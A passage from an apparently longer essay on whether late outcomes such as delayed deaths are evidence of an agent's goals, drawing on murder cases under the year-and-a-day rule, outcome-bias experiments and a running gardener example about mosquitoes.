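On 6 May 1994, Wilbert Rogers stabbed James Bowdery in the heart. Bowdery's heart stopped during surgery. Doctors revived him, but his brain had gone without oxygen for too long, and he remained in a coma until August 1995, when he died of a kidney infection, a common complication for patients in comas. He died about fifteen months after the stabbing, which is as long as the gardener's flowers take to reduce the mosquitoes.

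A Tennessee jury convicted Rogers of second-degree murder. The state's supreme court accepted that the year-and-a-day rule had been part of Tennessee law, then abolished it and upheld his conviction. Rogers objected that the court had changed the law after the event, but the US Supreme Court ruled against him five to four in *Rogers v. Tennessee* (2001). The majority held that courts may apply such a change to past conduct unless it was "unexpected and indefensible" under the earlier law. Most states that had recently considered the rule had dropped it, and no Tennessee court had ever used it to decide a murder case.

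The death and the court's decision therefore made it possible to convict Rogers of murder for what he did in May 1994, but neither could affect what he had been trying to do then, because both came later.

John Hinckley shot James Brady, President Reagan's press secretary, in the head on 30 March 1981 while trying to assassinate Reagan. Brady died on 4 August 2014, more than 33 years later, and a medical examiner in Virginia ruled the death a homicide. According to NPR (2014), a police spokesman in Washington said officers were investigating it as one.

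The bullet had damaged Brady's brain, which made it hard for him to manage food and saliva, and this led to pneumonia. Many other possible causes of death can arise over 33 years, but the examiner could trace the steps from the injury to the illness and so didn't have to rely on timing.

A medical examiner's finding of homicide concerns the cause of death, not guilt. *U.S. Attorney's Office Will Not Pursue Charges Against John W. Hinckley, Jr* gives two reasons for not charging Hinckley with the murder of James Brady, whom he shot in 1981 and who died in 2014. A jury had found Hinckley not guilty by reason of insanity in 1982, so prosecutors could no longer argue that he was sane when he shot Brady. The District of Columbia also still applied the year-and-a-day rule in 1981, which barred a murder charge if the victim died more than a year and a day after the injury.

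Either reason would have been enough. The verdict makes the case a poor test of how a late death bears on intention. A person can intend to kill and still be legally insane, so the verdict does not settle what Hinckley was trying to do to Brady. A new trial would have had to end in another finding of insanity, whatever the jurors thought he intended.

### Judging an attempt without its outcome

The year-and-a-day rule still allowed prosecutors to charge attempted murder. Pamela Banyard spent 18 months in a coma after a robber attacked her, and died in August 1988. Because she had survived for more than a year and a day, he could not be charged with murder. He received ten years in prison for attempted murder and robbery. The Law Reform Commission of Hong Kong notes that he would have received a life sentence if she had died after 11 months.

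The date of the victim's death greatly affected the man's sentence but had no bearing on whether he had meant to kill her. In English law, attempted murder requires an intention to kill, while someone who intended only serious injury can be guilty of murder. A murder conviction is therefore weaker evidence of an intention to kill than a conviction for attempted murder.

Carelessness is different because there is no aim to judge instead of the outcome. The commission points out that if someone's gross negligence led to a death after the limit, there might be no other offence to charge them with. Their conduct might not have been a crime without the death.

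Attempts are a useful test of the four views of goals because an observer has to judge an attempt without knowing its outcome. Suppose it is Wednesday, the gunman's victim is still alive, and nobody knows whether he will recover.

If a goal is a pattern in results, it is hard to explain how the gunman could already have been trying to kill when he fired. He may never have shot anyone before, and if the victim recovers, this shooting will never result in a death. The fact that shots like his tend to kill doesn't show that he was trying to, because an accidental shot at the same range would also tend to kill. An observer needs to know whether he would have aimed again after a miss, and the results of this shooting alone can't show that.

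If a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour, the observer can use the choices the gunman has already made. Aiming at the chest instead of the legs, for example, fits the goal of killing better than the goal of frightening. Whether the victim dies on Friday makes no difference to the gunman's MEG. But if the gunman pulled the trigger without knowing that the gun was unloaded, his MEG for killing would be zero even though he was clearly trying to kill, which is the same problem MEG has with the gardener's garlic.

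If a goal is what the agent would adjust to, the observer should ask whether the gunman would have fired if he had known that the victim would die that night anyway. The observer can't test this, but can consider what the gunman did between the shooting and the death. If he wanted only to frighten the victim, he had a reason to call an ambulance once he saw how badly the victim was hurt. Leaving the victim to bleed is evidence that he meant to kill, but it is weak evidence, because someone who shot the victim by mistake might also panic and run.

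If a goal is the agent's reason for acting, the attempt was complete as soon as the gunman fired in order to kill. The death matters to whether he succeeded, though it might not count as success if it came about through a deviant causal chain. This view fits the law of attempt most directly. Legal practice can't settle what goals are, but if an observer had to wait until Friday to identify the gunman's aim, it would be hard to explain why courts can convict people of attempted murder when their victims recover.

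### How outcomes sway observers

Even if an outcome is irrelevant to a judgement, people may find it hard to ignore. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decided to perform a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8% of patients. Students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70.

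The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but as a group those seven still rated successful decisions more highly. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had given successes higher average ratings.

The students might have suspected that the doctors had extra information. A later experiment made this implausible by using gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

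*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people. In the original experiment, each student had rated both the successes and the failures, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answers. This time each person read only one version. Success raised the ratings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect. Among people who said that outcomes should not count, the effect was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08).

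This is strong evidence that outcomes affect how people rate decisions, but less direct evidence about goals, because the aim of the operation was never in doubt. *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making* (Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, 2026) provides more direct evidence by asking about an agent's intention separately from the difference the agent made. Participants watched animations in which a red character tried to reach a star in time while a blue character moved boxes into or out of its way. One group judged whether Blue intended to help or hinder, another whether Red would have succeeded if Blue hadn't been there, and a third how responsible Blue was for the outcome.

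Their model of responsibility is a weighted sum:

responsibility = α + β₁ × intention + β₂ × difference made

The constant α and the two weights come from fitting the model to people's answers. In the first experiment, Red planned its route without thinking about Blue's intentions. In the second, Red tried to work out what Blue intended, so Blue could mislead it by pretending to help. The last three columns give the correlations between the predictions and people's judgements of responsibility.

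| Experiment | Weight on intention | Weight on difference made | Match using both | Match using intention only | Match using difference only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

On average, responsibility therefore seems to depend on both, but individuals differed. In the second experiment, the combined model fit best for only 14 of the 50 people who judged responsibility.

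The people judging Blue's intention also saw whether Red reached the star. A model that used inverse planning to infer that intention from Blue's moves still matched their answers closely, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.94. This suggests that the outcome did not distort their judgements much, at least when they could watch every move.

It also matters whether people are judging how responsible the agent is or how the agent acted. Someone who holds a gunman more responsible after his victim dies isn't necessarily mistaken, since the gunman has now caused a death. But the death alone doesn't show that he aimed more carefully than the evidence had suggested.

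None of these experiments varied the delay before the outcome. A simple test would be to describe the same stabbing to three groups of people, telling one that the victim died the next day, another that the victim died fifteen months later, and the third that the victim recovered. If people judge the attacker's intention separately from the harm, all three groups should give similar answers about intention.

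### When an outcome is fair evidence of an aim

Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be useful evidence when the decision maker knew something the observer doesn't. If an operation fails, an observer who doesn't know the odds can reasonably suspect that they were poor and that the surgeon knew it. But Baron and Hershey add that an outcome reveals nothing about what the decision maker wanted.

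An outcome seems to be evidence of an agent's goal only when we don't already know exactly what the agent did. Suppose someone hears a shot in the next room and finds a man with a bullet wound. If a gunman who is trying to hit someone succeeds 60% of the time, and one who fires only to frighten hits him 5% of the time, the wound favours the explanation that the gunman meant to hit the man by 12 to 1. But if a camera had recorded exactly where the gun was pointing when it fired, the wound would add no evidence about the gunman's intent, because his intent affects whether he hits the man only through how he fires.

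In Baron and Hershey's experiments, people knew both the choice and the odds, so the outcome gave them no further information about the decision, and its influence on their judgments was a bias. In ordinary life, observers usually know less about the action, and the outcome can provide some of the missing information. How much it provides depends on how strongly the agent's aim affects the chance of that outcome.

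Late outcomes often add very little evidence about an agent's goal. Suppose a gardener who wants fewer mosquitoes matches her plant to the soil in 80% of springs, and one who doesn't care matches it in 50%. As before, mosquitoes decline 60% of the time after a match and 40% of the time otherwise. Mosquitoes then decline for 56% of the gardeners who want fewer of them and 50% of those who don't care.

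| What the observer learns | How strongly it favours an aim to reduce mosquitoes |
|---|---|
| In September, she refuses a cheap offer to clear out the pond. | 4.5 to 1 |
| In April, her plant matches the soil. | 1.6 to 1 |
| Next summer, mosquitoes decline, and the observer never knew whether the plant matched the soil. | 1.12 to 1 |
| Next summer, mosquitoes decline, and the observer already knew that the plant matched the soil. | 1 to 1 (no evidence) |

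An observer who saw only the mosquitoes would need six declines in a row to reach odds of about 2 to 1. The outcome would be somewhat more informative if her aim also affected later actions that the observer had not seen, such as protecting the pond through the winter. Without such actions, a longer delay usually weakens evidence about aims, as it does evidence about causes. In Bowdery's case, the wound to his heart was evidence of what Rogers intended in May 1994, but the kidney infection fifteen months later added almost no evidence of that intent.

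An observer can also learn from a late outcome what an action does. Someone who had never heard of the dragonflies might first think of reducing mosquitoes as a possible goal when mosquito numbers fall. The observer then has good reason to consider that goal, but the gardener could have had it only if she expected the effect when she planted.

Hindsight is likely to mislead observers at this step. Baron and Hershey describe an experiment by Baruch Fischhoff (1975), in which people who knew how a story ended overestimated how likely that ending would have seemed to people who didn't know it. Similarly, after the mosquitoes decline, an observer may find the link with flowers obvious and assume that the gardener always knew about it. As a precaution, the observer can write down in autumn how likely it seems that she is trying to reduce mosquitoes, and why. If the observer is much more confident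 the following summer but has learned only that the mosquitoes declined, the change is probably due to hindsight.
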